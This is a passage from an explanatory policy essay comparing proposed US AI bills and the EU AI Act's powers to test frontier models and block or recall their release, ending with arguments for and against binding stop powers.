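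The bill gives the secretary the power to stop a release. Evaluators need a licence, but releasing a model stays lawful unless the secretary acts. This power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit seems designed to prevent another June directive, but officials could still claim that an export control rested on some other ground.

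The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) might not cover Heron. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If Heron's developer used only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, as in the earlier example, the secretary couldn't issue an order however well Heron did against the replica hospital.

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two new rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden some.

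Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is a licensing bill. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the assessment. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The important difference is that everybody would know a licence existed, and Congress could debate its terms.

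The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November that described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved.

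Whether the SAFE AI Act amounts to a licensing scheme depends on what happens if the evaluators haven't finished testing Heron by 1 June. If the developer could launch anyway, the bill would combine compulsory testing with a strong stop power. If the developer had to wait for the evaluators to confirm that Heron met the standards, it would in effect need a licence.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would have doubled five times by then, a 32-fold increase.

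The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the clearest example of compulsory testing with a non-binding result. It would bar developers from deploying a model unless they first took part in a federal testing programme, but they could still deploy one that did badly in the tests. The programme's main purpose would be to give Congress evidence for later rules.

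### The European Union's power to restrict models

The EU already has the power to stop a model. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval to put it on the market. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce these duties.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this if the company's documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.

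Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

European officials therefore don't have to rely on a law about arms exports, and companies can read the rules in advance. But the process is slow, because the Commission must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for any measures. The company may settle the matter during that dialogue by offering to fix the problem. These steps suit a dispute over poor safeguards, but would take too long for a model whose weights anyone can download on launch day.

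| Proposal or law | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | A government evaluator | Nobody, under the proposal itself | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Government-licensed private evaluators | The commerce secretary, for 45 and then 90 days | No |
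| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission, using fines | No |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Yes, if release must wait for the test |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Yes |

### Should testers' findings be able to stop a release?

The best argument against giving officials the power to block a model is that they would misuse it. Congress can't reserve the power for sensible administrations. A president who disliked a company could call its model a catastrophic risk, or let officials hold it back until the company changed the model's answers on politics. The tests are also immature, so a court would struggle to tell whether officials had reached a finding honestly or because it suited them. Companies would become less open with the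 testers, since any internal document they handed over might become evidence for an order against them.

But officials took Fable 5 off the market without any such law. Lacking a purpose-built power, the government relied on an older one that didn't define danger, required no hearing and allowed almost no judicial review. This is a good reply as long as the new power replaces the old ones. Otherwise a hostile administration would have both. The reply also doesn't fully answer the point about openness, because companies probably would share less in a voluntary programme if the results could stop a launch. The government might then have to make access compulsory.

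The best argument against this approach is that testing without the power to block a release fails when it matters most, because advice and requests only work on companies willing to listen. If a desperate start-up ignored a finding that its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the government would know about the danger but have no lawful way to prevent a disaster. If the model were open-weight, officials could not recall it after launch.

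Defenders of non-binding tests can reply that early warning is valuable in itself, and that companies often hold back dangerous models without an order, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. There also seems to be no public case of a company releasing a model after state testers had found a danger that severe. This reply is fairly convincing for Heron, because under the disclosure schedule the maker of the hospital software learns about the flaw by 27 March, more than nine weeks before the launch on 1 June. The launch is much less dangerous once the maker has fixed the flaw.

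The reply is weak in the case of the virus, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in the short time between a test and a launch. A government could therefore use its power to stop a launch only for dangers that people couldn't fix in time after a warning, and rely on testing and disclosure for the rest. The power would have to apply before release to work on open-weight models. Testing would also have to be compulsory, because a company that expected a stop order could otherwise avoid it by not submitting the model.
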